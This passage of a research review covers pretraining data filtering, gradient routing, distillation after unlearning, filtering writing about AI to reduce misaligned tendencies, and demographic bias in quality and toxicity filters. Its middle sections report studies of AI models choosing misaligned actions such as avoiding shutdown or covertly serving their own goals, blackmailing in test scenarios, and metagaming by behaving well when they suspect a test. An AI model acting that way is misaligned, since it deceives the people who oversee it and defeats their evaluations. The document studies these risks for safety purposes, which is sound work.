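In ordinary training, each text produces a gradient, which gives the size and direction of the change to every parameter. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the text. In simplified form, the change to parameter j after text x is

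Δθ_j = −η · m_j(x) · ∂L(x)/∂θ_j

Here η is the learning rate, and the mask m_j(x) is 1 if text x may change parameter j and 0 otherwise. For text on the unwanted subject, the mask is 1 only for the reserved parameters.

Developers who have the labels needed for routing could also just filter the data. Routing has the advantage that it can catch related text that nobody labelled, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In one demonstration, they routed the word "California" to a single position in a model's internal activity. That position also came to represent "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not routed those words. Once some parameters specialise in a subject, similar text tends to change those parameters too.

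Shilov and colleagues measured how much a model still learns from unlabelled text. In their experiment with English and Spanish stories, they left 20% of the Spanish, about 144 million tokens, without a label. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. If they had filtered out the labelled Spanish instead, the model would have learned from all the unlabelled text. Leakage from unlabelled text shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

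Their Wikipedia experiment was more realistic. The reserved parameters were one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units in each layer. At any given level of general ability, the model was worse at biology than either filtered model. Undoing this took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for the broader filter, though the model may have recovered slowly partly because it was slightly weaker overall. When the researchers allowed for this, it recovered much like a model with the narrower filter. Routing also slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5% or 6%.

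Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once. They added four small modules to an 800-million-parameter model and routed virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code to separate modules. Deleting or switching off a module removed about as much ability as filtering out its subject. Since the modules can be on or off in any combination, one training run can replace 16 (2⁴) separately filtered models.

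They also compared routing with maximum-entropy training, an unlearning method that makes a model's predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible. Fine-tuning on only about half a million tokens per subject reversed most of the unlearning, while the models with modules removed were about as resistant to this fine-tuning as filtered models. When the researchers labelled only half of the data, routing worked much better than filtering. The models with modules removed predicted text on the unwanted subjects as well as an unfiltered model 60% of the way through its training, compared with 85% for the filtered models.

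Routing is still unproven as a practical safeguard. These researchers judged their models by loss and did not test whether the separation survives post-training. They also think commercial developers may find the method too complicated. A developer who releases the weights would have to delete the module first, because switching it back on restores the ability immediately. Shilov and colleagues expect their models to be as vulnerable to supplied documents as filtered models are.

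### Distilling an unlearned model

The fresh network in Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment suggests another way to make unlearning last, which is to distill the unlearned model into a new one. Distillation trains one model, the student, to copy the predictions of another, the teacher. If the teacher has unlearned a subject, its predictions contain little information about that subject, and a student that starts from random parameters has no hidden knowledge to recover.

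Lee and colleagues applied three unlearning methods (gradient difference, maximum-entropy training and RMU), then distilled each resulting model into a student. Distillation made the unlearning much harder to undo for all three methods, and some students relearned the unwanted skill almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. However, the teacher's performance limits the student's. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU cut accuracy on the permitted problems to 62%, compared with 80% for maximum-entropy training, and the RMU student also did worse than the maximum-entropy student.

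Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher. They mixed the teacher's parameters θ with random noise N:

θ_student = (1 − α)θ + αβN

The student then trains until it has recovered the teacher's permitted abilities. A higher α destroys more of the hidden knowledge but requires more training to repair the student, while β sets the strength of the noise. At its most thorough setting, the method was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% as much compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas a filter has to classify every document.

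The method gave weaker results on Gemma-2-2B, an existing Google model. It made the removal of WMDP knowledge more durable, but the general exam score fell by an average of 4.88 points, and other methods offered a similar balance between durability and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the short repair phase, which used text amounting to only 0.015% of the pretraining corpus. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that a longer phase would fix the problem in a model of this size. Their relearning attacks on the small models also lasted only 500 steps, compared with 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance*. Unlearning the subject first would add little cost for developers who already distil large models into smaller ones to save money.

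In the table below, reversibility means how easily the developer can restore the knowledge, for example for trusted users, and durability means how well the removal holds up when someone else fine-tunes the model.

| Method | Cost | Reversibility | Selectivity | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Under 1% extra computing in *Deep Ignorance*, but a new training run for each version | Low: needs further training on the removed text | General ability mostly intact, with some loss in neighbouring subjects | Highest in large tests, but under $100 of computing may undo it if the text is available |
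| RMU and circuit breaking | A short round of further training | High: the developer can keep the original model | Good if well tuned; circuit breaking also blocks supplied documents | Low: harmless fine-tuning can undo circuit breaking |
| Gradient routing | About 5–6% slower learning in one study; one run gives many versions | High: the developer can keep the module and switch it on | Close to filtering, and better when labels are missing | Similar to filtering, in small models judged by loss |
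| Distillation after unlearning | 60–80% of retraining in small models | High: the developer can keep the original model | Good in small models, but a loss of about five points on a general exam in Gemma-2-2B | Close to filtering in small models, over short attacks |

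## Filtering what models read about AI

Web text includes a lot of writing about AI, from research papers to films in which a computer lies to its makers or refuses to let them switch it off. Some researchers worry that a model trained on enough of this material will behave the same way once a developer turns it into an AI assistant. If so, developers could make models safer by removing writing about AI from the training data. Earlier experiments give some reason to doubt this, because filtering has worked less well on tendencies than on knowledge. But a belief about how AI systems usually behave is arguably a kind of knowledge, so filtering might work better on it than on other tendencies.

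### Where the idea came from

If a text introduces a pirate, a base model continues it the way pirates talk in books. "AI assistant" is also a character, and the model may base it partly on what people have written about AI. This could happen through out-of-context learning, in which a model learns a statement such as "AI systems hide their goals from developers" during training and later acts on it in a conversation that doesn't mention it.

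The term self-fulfilling misalignment comes from *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), a post by Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout. Turner argued that a model trained to predict blog posts about powerful AI having bad goals is more likely to adopt bad goals. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models and compare remedies at small scale. If the results held up, he wanted AI companies to apply the remedies to large models. Essays by Janus (2022) and Joe Carlsmith (2024) had already influenced some of the people who later tested the idea.

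The evidence at the time came mostly from fine-tuning finished models on documents about AI. A commenter on Turner's post called for a harder test of sprinkling gloomy text about AI into pretraining data and seeing whether the effect remained strong. Others were sceptical. *Consider keeping your threat models private* points out that Hu and colleagues had needed "mountains of data" to get their largest effects in an earlier experiment. The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* rejects the suggestion that the group should stop writing about AI takeover in case it helps to cause one. Turner himself described the idea as still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

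### The *Alignment Pretraining* experiment

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the pretraining test with four models of 6.9 billion parameters each. The models shared a design and differed only in what their training data contained about AI. Each run took about 20,000 H100-hours. The unfiltered model reused the pretraining of the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* and then had the same amount of midtraining as that model.

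For the filtered model, the researchers used a blocklist to find general discussion of AI and negative mentions of intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. They removed the flagged documents and repeated some of the others to replace the lost text.

The remaining two models trained on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their data. Six language models wrote nearly 15 million of these documents as research papers, news articles, lectures, science fiction and film summaries. In one set, an AI behaves well in a high-stakes situation, and in the other it behaves badly. The documents explain why the AI rejected the alternative.

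To measure the effect, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned. The misaligned action would always help an AI pursue almost any goal, for example by gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. In one question, the model is in charge of designing its successor, and can make the new model follow the developers' goals or secretly serve the old model's goals. The prompt tells the model that it is an AI assistant. The researchers averaged the results over eight versions of each prompt, with the answers in both orders.

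The researchers generated stories only for the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, with about 2,800 stories of each kind per question. They held back the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks, to test whether the effect carried over to situations the stories did not target.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, held-out textbook questions |
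|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering cut misaligned choices by about a third on the article questions and nearly half on the held-out ones, a good result for a filter aimed at a tendency. But adding stories of well-behaved AI worked much better, and using both did about as well as using the stories alone.

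The results give less support to the original hypothesis, which concerns negative writing about AI in particular. The blocklist removed most discussion of AI, whether friendly or hostile, so the filtered model's improvement does not show which kind mattered. The bad stories, a more direct test, raised misaligned choices by six points on the questions they were written for but had no effect on the held-out questions.

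It also matters that each question has only two answers. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, and so would a model that always picked whichever option came first, because the researchers averaged over both orders. The unfiltered model's 45% is therefore close to what a model with no view would score, and the 51% after training on bad stories is closer still. Suppose a model guesses on a share g of the questions and picks the aligned action on all the others. Its rate of misaligned choices would be

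rate = g / 2

On that assumption, the unfiltered model guessed on 90% of the article questions, the filtered model on 62% and the model with good stories on 18%. The assumption is probably too simple, since a model could strongly prefer the misaligned action on some questions and the aligned one on others. But the averages do not establish that ordinary web text had made the unfiltered model inclined to misbehave. They would be similar if the model had no settled expectation of what an AI assistant would do until it learned one from several million stories.

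The comparison between filtering and adding stories was also somewhat uneven, because the stories were written to match particular test questions, whereas the blocklist covered AI in general. The 6% on held-out questions shows that the model did more than memorise answers, but Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, and they cover similar risks.

Tice and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as minimal. After post-training, the average score on seven standard tests was 49% for the unfiltered model, 48% for the filtered one and 45% for the model trained on good stories throughout. Some individual scores fell much further. With the good stories, the score on an easy school science test fell from 85% to 74%, and on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 66% to 55%. When the researchers added the stories only late in training, the science score fell by two points, but the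 score on MMLU, a general exam, fell from 53% to 47%. They lacked the resources to repeat the pretraining runs, so some of this may be chance, but few developers would call an eleven-point fall minimal if it held up in repeated runs.

### What survived post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by direct preference optimisation on 270,000 pairs of answers. Given a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on good stories. Training on good stories therefore had a benefit that this post-training did not provide.

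The safety examples that Tice and colleagues used in post-training were mostly about toxic content and people misusing the model, while the test questions were about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. The researchers think this mismatch explains why post-training slightly raised misaligned choices in the model trained on stories about AI behaving well, and they acknowledge that it complicates any comparison between post-training and training on the stories. A company whose post-training directly addressed deception and power-seeking might need the stories less.

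The strangest result is that the model trained on bad stories had the highest rate of misaligned choices before post-training but did better than the unfiltered model afterwards, with or without the instruction to be harmless. Tice and colleagues suggest that the bad examples made the behaviour easier for post-training to target, as Li and colleagues had found with toxic posts. That may be right, but when they added bad stories only late in training, the increase in misaligned choices survived post-training. An explanation would have to account for why bad stories help when they are present from early on but hurt when they are added only late. The model with bad stories throughout also seemed to become more aligned during midtraining, while it was still training on more of them. Tice and colleagues say they have no clear explanation for these patterns, and with only one run of each kind,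 it is hard to know which of them are due to chance.

Good stories worked well even when added late in training. The researchers took the finished unfiltered base model and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them good stories. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen about ten times as many good-story tokens throughout its training. Stories therefore have a practical advantage over filtering, because a developer can add them to an existing base model but has to restart pretraining to leave text out.

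The benefit also persisted after further fine-tuning on harmless data, but it did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of unsafe examples begins to misbehave in unrelated situations.

### Values or expectations about a character

Tice and colleagues say that their questions measure how a model predicts an "AI assistant" persona will behave. They call what they are trying to change the alignment prior, meaning the range of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when prompted to act as a particular persona. For a single question, this amounts to a probability:

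P(action | situation, "You are an AI assistant")

A model could learn from its training data that AI systems behave well, just as it learns from novels that butlers are discreet. That would raise its score on these questions without giving it values that apply to any other character. On this reading, the experiment changed the model's expectation about AI, and the filter worked as well as it did because such an expectation is closer to a fact about the world than to a tendency such as rudeness.

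The distinction matters less for a finished assistant, because post-training makes the model respond as the assistant nearly all the time. If the model predicts that the assistant will be honest, it will tend to write honest answers. The differences persist after post-training, which supports this view. However, choosing between two written options is easier than behaving well in a long task, where the model has to identify the honest option itself and may lose something by choosing it. Models of this size are too weak for realistic tests of that kind, and Tice and colleagues leave those tests to future work.

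Researchers could learn more from the existing models by changing the character in the prompt. If the good stories also led a model to make better choices when told to play a bank manager or a civil servant, the stories would have changed something more general than its expectations about AI.

Anthropic has some evidence from more capable models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found that it helped to train older Claude models on documents about the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and on stories of AI systems behaving well. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's results on that test but not in separate audits. These findings support adding documents, but they are also a reason to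 be careful with the 9% in *Alignment Pretraining*, because its stories closely followed the questions. An audit by people who had not seen the stories would be a stronger check than the textbook questions.

### Traits that pass through filters

A filter can remove a trait only if the trait depends on text that the filter can find, and work on later stages of training suggests that traits often don't. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most safety-relevant traits of Gemini models seem to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not from reinforcement learning. It also reports that deleting the fine-tuning examples that show a bad trait often works poorly as a way to remove the trait.

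Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) looks for the reason. The team studied three traits: blackmailing someone in a contrived test scenario, doubting that the year is really 2026, and expressing distress after a user repeatedly says the model is wrong. They fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 prompts, changing only which model had written the answers. The fine-tuned model blackmailed and doubted the date when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but did so much less when they came from other companies' models.

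The team then changed the answers to small groups of prompts. For date confusion, they picked the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where an answer involved role-play. Using Gemini's answers for only those prompts produced the trait, and replacing only those answers with another model's prevented it. But when the team deleted the same prompts and left Gemini's other answers in place, the trait hardly changed.

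So a filter can find the right examples and still not stop the model from learning the trait. The remaining answers may contain versions of the trait too mild for a filter to notice, or they may all fit a character who would also have the trait. The team could not tell which. Replacing an answer, unlike deleting it, gives the model another way of behaving to learn from. That could also be part of why good stories did more than filtering in *Alignment Pretraining*.

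In other cases the remaining data does not even appear related to the trait. In 2025 Anthropic published work on what it calls subliminal learning. The researchers prompted a model to love owls and had it write nothing but lists of numbers. When they fine-tuned another model on these lists, that model preferred owls too. Misaligned behaviour passed between models in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect depends on both models starting from the same parameters. The models in the blackmail experiment started from different parameters, so Google DeepMind does not think subliminal learning explains its results.

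Leaving data out can even create a preference. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained the small model Llama-3.2-1B to continue lists with random numbers that had not been chosen by another model. They estimated how much training on each number would make the model more or less likely to name the elephant as its favourite animal. They then retrained the model from the start, using loss masking to skip the 27% of numbers estimated to reduce that likelihood most. The share of answers naming elephants rose from 17% before training to 80%. Skipping the numbers estimated to increase the likelihood most brought the share close to zero, while skipping numbers at random made no difference. An ordinary filter would be unlikely to have this effect by accident, and the numbers that worked varied between models and even between runs of the same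 recipe. Long and Paulo call the work preliminary and do not know why the method works.

A person who checked the data in these experiments would probably have approved it. They would probably also have approved the data in an example that the researcher Owain Evans described to Zershaaneh Qureshi in a 2026 podcast interview. His team trained a model on harmless facts about Adolf Hitler's tastes, such as his favourite soup and favourite composer. The model inferred whose tastes they were and began to identify as Hitler.

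All of this concerns fine-tuning and may not carry over to pretraining. Very little web text comes from a model that shares its starting parameters with the one in training, so subliminal learning should be rare in pretraining. Web text also has many authors, so deleting some of it should be less likely to leave thousands of examples of one consistent character. The nearest thing to a direct test is in *Alignment Pretraining*, where filtering reduced misaligned choices. But that filter removed most of what the corpus contained about AI, while Google DeepMind deleted only the examples most closely tied to a trait. A narrower pretraining filter, aimed only at stories of misbehaving AI, might fail as the fine-tuning filters did.

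Some traits seem to start in pretraining. When Google DeepMind fine-tuned its base model on the data used for Olmo 3, an open model, the result still expressed more distress than Olmo fine-tuned on the same data. If that difference comes from pretraining, filtering the fine-tuning data would not remove it.

### Withholding details of training and testing

Developers could also filter out facts about how they train, test and monitor their models. Tice and colleagues raised this in *Alignment Pretraining*, where they otherwise favour adding text over removing it. A model that has read detailed discussions of how researchers monitor models' written reasoning might be better at working out when someone is watching.

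Cameron Tice, writing as Cam (2026), developed the idea in November 2026 in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them*. He suggests that companies remove information about specific training environments, tests and oversight methods from the pretraining data of potentially dangerous models. His main concern is metagaming, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight mechanisms outside the scenario the model has been given. A model that does this can behave well because it suspects a test, in which case developers learn little from the test about how it behaves elsewhere. Tice argues that such reasoning would be less useful to a model that knew fewer specifics, and that developers could then catch failures for longer.

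Tice is confident that this would be somewhat useful, but says his reasons rest heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. His group, Geodesic Research, is running experiments, and he wants to see more evidence before anyone makes formal recommendations.

An earlier post, *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, proposes broader filtering. In the crudest version, developers would drop the main forums for discussing AI alignment and all the machine-learning papers on arXiv, where most researchers in the field post their work. The post suggests that this might make models much safer with almost no loss of general ability. That seems optimistic now that companies use their models to write code and do AI research, because a model trained without those papers would presumably be worse at both.

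A model trained without this material would also be worse at helping people make AI safe. The same post considers this objection and proposes pretraining without the material, testing the resulting model, and fine-tuning it on alignment research only once the developers are convinced that it is safe. O'Brien's suggestion of a separate model for registered biologists takes the same approach. But the model most involved in safety research would then know the most about how developers oversee it, so a mistake in the earlier tests would have serious consequences.

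These details are in some ways easier to filter than attitudes to AI, because they are factual and people usually discuss them in technical language, which a classifier can recognise. But they are also very niche, and filtering has not produced durable safeguards against niche scientific topics. A capable model might infer how a test works from general knowledge of machine learning, or look it up if it can search the web.

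A filtered model might also learn to look for tests during reinforcement learning. OpenAI found that metagaming increased in o3 and later models during reinforcement learning aimed at improving their abilities. A model rewarded for satisfying graders gets a lot of practice working out what they reward, whatever its pretraining data left out. Filtering could still keep it from learning the names and workings of particular tests, but probably wouldn't stop it from learning to look for them.

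Researchers who worry about this could instead stop publishing the details. *Consider keeping your threat models private* discusses sharing new accounts of how AI might cause harm only with the organisations best placed to act on them. It notes that this would make it harder for researchers elsewhere to work on the most serious risks. Filtering avoids that problem, since people could keep publishing while companies left the material out of training, but it would rely on every company that trains a dangerous model to filter its data.

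An experiment could test the proposal by training one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then comparing how well each recognises a test and whether it behaves differently when it does. The models in most filtering experiments are probably too small to metagame much, so a convincing experiment would need larger models and a far larger budget.

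## Quality filters and whose text they discard

Developers use the filters described so far to keep something harmful out of a model. They discard far more text because they consider it low-quality, hoping to make the model more capable. To do this automatically, they need a working definition of good writing, but people write differently depending on where they live, their work and their subject. A quality filter can therefore remove one group's writing more often than another's without anyone intending it. Filters for sexual and abusive content can do the same.

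### Two definitions of quality

One definition is resemblance to text that developers already trust. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a simple classifier to tell a trusted collection from random web pages. The collection combined Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. A page's quality score was the classifier's estimate of how likely it was to come from that collection:

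quality(x) = P(trusted | x)

For its first LLaMA models, Meta used the same idea with a different collection, the pages that Wikipedia articles cite as references.

Such collections come from a fairly narrow group of writers. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) examined OpenWebText, a public copy of the Reddit-linked pages. 1% of its 311,000 sites supplied 75% of the documents, and the largest contributors were British and American news outlets such as the BBC and the Guardian.

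The other definition of quality relies on a language model's ratings. For FineWeb-Edu, a large model rated a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a smaller classifier trained on those ratings predicted scores for the rest.

### Which abilities gain and which lose

Longpre and colleagues tested the first definition alongside their toxicity filters. They used a classifier that Google had built for earlier models, with Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites as the trusted text. The table shows how question-answering scores changed for each source of questions, as a percentage of the unfiltered model's score.

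| Text removed from C4 | Wikipedia | Web | Books | Biomedical | Academic | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-rated 9% | +1.2 | +0.7 | −2.2 | +6.1 | +6.4 | +4.7 | +2.5 |
| Lowest-rated 16% | −1.2 | +1.0 | −4.0 | +3.7 | −0.3 | +3.2 | +1.0 |
| Lowest-rated 27% | −0.3 | +0.8 | −3.5 | +1.8 | +1.0 | +1.9 | +1.2 |
| Lowest-rated 54% | −1.2 | +0.8 | −6.7 | +1.7 | +0.8 | +2.0 | +0.7 |
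| Highest-rated 27% | −5.0 | −4.5 | +2.1 | −2.2 | −2.7 | +1.2 | −3.1 |

The average improved even when the filter removed more than half of the corpus, although the mildest filter did best. Although books were used to define quality, questions about books were the only kind on which every quality filter lowered performance, and removing the highest-rated text raised it. The classifier tends to give biomedical and academic writing low ratings, but performance on questions in those fields improved the most with mild filtering. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since there was only one model per setting. Models trained on the filtered data were also better at identifying toxic text and more likely to write it, so a developer who filters only for quality may need to do more about toxicity.

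Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026), in *TBDFILTERING*, tested the second definition at Google. They sorted web documents into a tree of clusters, with broad groups of similar documents at the top and narrow ones at the bottom. Starting from the top, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate up to 100 samples from each cluster. They kept the whole cluster if the average rating was high enough, discarded it if the average was low enough, and otherwise moved down to the smaller clusters inside it. Gemini had to rate less than 10% of the samples they had divided the corpus into.

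The researchers compared the FineWeb-Edu prompt and their own prompt, which does not focus on education, with FineWeb-Edu's existing classifier. For each filter, they trained Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens from each of three corpora. The table gives the average change across the nine combinations of model size and corpus, relative to training on a random sample.

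| Test | Tree filter, educational prompt | Tree filter, general prompt | FineWeb-Edu classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | +14.0% | +10.3% | +11.0% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | +7.5% | +10.7% | +1.1% |
| MMLU (general exam) | +4.5% | +1.5% | −0.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | +3.4% | +3.9% | −0.1% |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | +2.4% | +3.8% | 0.0% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | +1.4% | +2.8% | −0.3% |
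| PIQA (physical common sense) | +1.4% | +1.9% | −0.5% |
| SIQA (social situations) | +0.9% | +1.7% | −0.6% |

School science scores improved most, as expected when selecting educational text. The gains from the general prompt were more even. The existing classifier lowered five of the eight scores, but by so little that the losses may be noise. Busa-Fekete and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between the tree and the classifier is also inconclusive, because different language models supplied the ratings.

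All eight tests ask factual or common-sense questions in standard English. A filter could make a model worse at writing poetry or understanding a dialect without affecting any of these scores, so good benchmark results don't show that the discarded text was worthless.

### Who loses text to word lists and toxicity filters

C4's list of obscenities was originally meant to keep bad words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list. They estimated each document's dialect with a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets and census data about the places the tweets came from.

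| Most likely dialect | Documents removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other English | 7.2% |

The word list was a poor filter for pornography. When Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 excluded documents by subject, only 31% fell into groups that were mostly sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. The list was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientations than mentions of racial or ethnic groups. In small samples of excluded documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

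The word list removed 42% of the documents in African American English, but these were already very rare in the corpus. They make up 0.07% of the documents in C4 and, based on the removal rates, made up only about 0.11% before the word list was applied. Most of the imbalance therefore comes from what the crawl collected, from earlier cleaning steps or from a dialect model that works poorly on web pages, and dropping the word list would do little to correct it.

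Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) measured how often filters remove mentions of people of different genders and origins in *What Are They Filtering Out?*. They found about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people in each of five samples of web pages and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. In the table, "post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

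| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase (list of slurs) | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check (classifier) | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality, resemblance to Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
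| Quality, resemblance to OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

The harm filters generally removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, sometimes three or four times as often. But they removed so little that the balance barely changed. Women accounted for about 21.5% of all mentions before C4's word list was applied and 21.2% after. The OpenWebText quality filter raised their share to about 24.7% because it removed mentions of men more often.

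Part of the gender gap arises because the filters are meant to remove sexual content. The occupation they removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. Other removals look like mistakes. The most common matches for C4's word list included "dick", which is also a man's name, and the most common matches for the list of slurs included "married to".

Quality filters are no substitute for harm filters, because toxic sentences can be more likely than others to pass them. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences but 90.5% of those that a harm filter had flagged. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of the flagged ones.

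A follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), examined other identities in sentences that at least one of four harm filters had flagged. C4's word list flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The figures were 61.4% for women, 47.3% for men and 99.3% for Central Americans. Every sentence had already failed at least one filter, so these are not removal rates for ordinary text. The 99.3% rate may also mean that many of those sentences came from similar pages, such as sexual advertisements.

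Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. That figure probably overstates the filters' error rate, because Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences because the automatic systems disagreed on them.

Old books and newspapers have a similar problem. Arnett and colleagues found that a toxicity classifier trained on modern web text gave higher scores to historical text with many capital letters, or with words such as "fear" and "army".

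### Who loses text to quality and language filters

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt a GPT-3-style filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers to see whose writing it favours. They then compared each newspaper's average score with facts about the school and its area. With the other factors held constant, articles from a wholly rural county scored 6.9 percentage points lower than articles from a wholly urban one. Scores rose by 0.6 points for every ten-point increase in the share of adults with degrees, and by one point each time local home values doubled.

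These effects add up. Suppose one school is in a wholly urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $400,000. Another is in a wholly rural county where the figures are 20% and $100,000. The expected gap in their average scores is

6.9 + (0.059 × 40) + (1.0 × 2) ≈ 11.3 points

The effect of home values counts twice because going from $100,000 to $400,000 takes two doublings. The gap is an average, and all the factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools.

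The filter's score depends more on what students write about than on where they live. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five points. The comparison between schools did not adjust for subject or length, so differences in subject may explain some of the rural papers' lower scores.

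The filter's scores also agreed poorly with other measures of text quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between news sites that fact-checkers rate reliable and those they rate unreliable. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than amateur fiction. For essays from an English-language exam, the filter's score depended far more on which question the student answered than on the examiner's mark.

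Most web pages don't include facts about their authors, so for *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where people or organisations describe themselves. They extracted subjects, occupations and locations from those pages and ran ten filters on another page from each site. The table shows the extremes for the filter rules used for Gopher, a DeepMind model. These rules check features such as length, repetition and common English words.

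| Grouped by | Least often removed | Most often removed |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Law, 19% | Women's fashion, 47% |
| Occupation | Counsellors, 16% | Jewellery designers, 42% |
| Region | Northern Europe, 26% | Eastern Asia, 31% |
| Type of author | Individuals, 25.9% | Organisations, 28.3% |

Fashion and jewellery sites tend to consist of pictures and product names, so they contain little text that could pass the rules. Nearly every filter removed organisations' sites more often than individuals', although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can pay for editing.

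One study used quality classifiers to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of pages overall, then checked which groups lost more than 10%. A GPT-3-style classifier removed 33% of the pages by home inspectors and 23% of those by estate agents. When set to keep only the top 10% of pages, it kept 38% of those by news correspondents and 37% of those by game developers. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations did slightly worse on average. Subject generally affected quality scores more than region did, which suggests that these classifiers partly select for the subjects that Wikipedia, news sites and Reddit users cover.

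Region mattered more for filters meant only to detect English. CLD2, a language detector used for the Pile, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages do mix languages, for example with a Chinese translation below the English. In others, foreign names and places caused the detectors to misidentify the language. Pages from Asia still scored lowest after Lucy and colleagues adjusted for subject and length. They found no significant link between a country's scores and its gross domestic product.

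None of these studies tested a filter based on a language model's ratings, such as FineWeb-Edu's. Such a filter could keep quite different people's text than the older filters did, and the older results cannot show which groups it favours.

### Harm in trained models

These measurements of web text show what filters remove, but not whether removing it makes a model worse. Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on filtered data to work poorly on text by and about minorities, but they did not train any models to test this. Neither did Gururangan and colleagues, Lucy and colleagues, or Stranisci and Hardmeier.

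In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) did measure harm in models, by applying several detoxification methods to GPT-2 and testing how well it then predicted harmless tweets. One method, which steers the model's internal activity away from toxicity, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". They also compared tweets in African American English with versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English. Perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions before any detoxification, and almost 400 times as high under a strong setting of another method. People who compared the models' writing also found that quality fell further when the prompt was in African American English.

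However, Xu and colleagues changed a finished model or its output, not its pretraining data. The cause they identify still applies to filtering. The methods all relied on online comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. Labellers often misjudge African American English as toxic, and a lot of abuse mentions minorities, so a classifier learns to associate both the dialect and mentions of minorities with toxicity. A pretraining filter built on the same labels would make the same mistakes.

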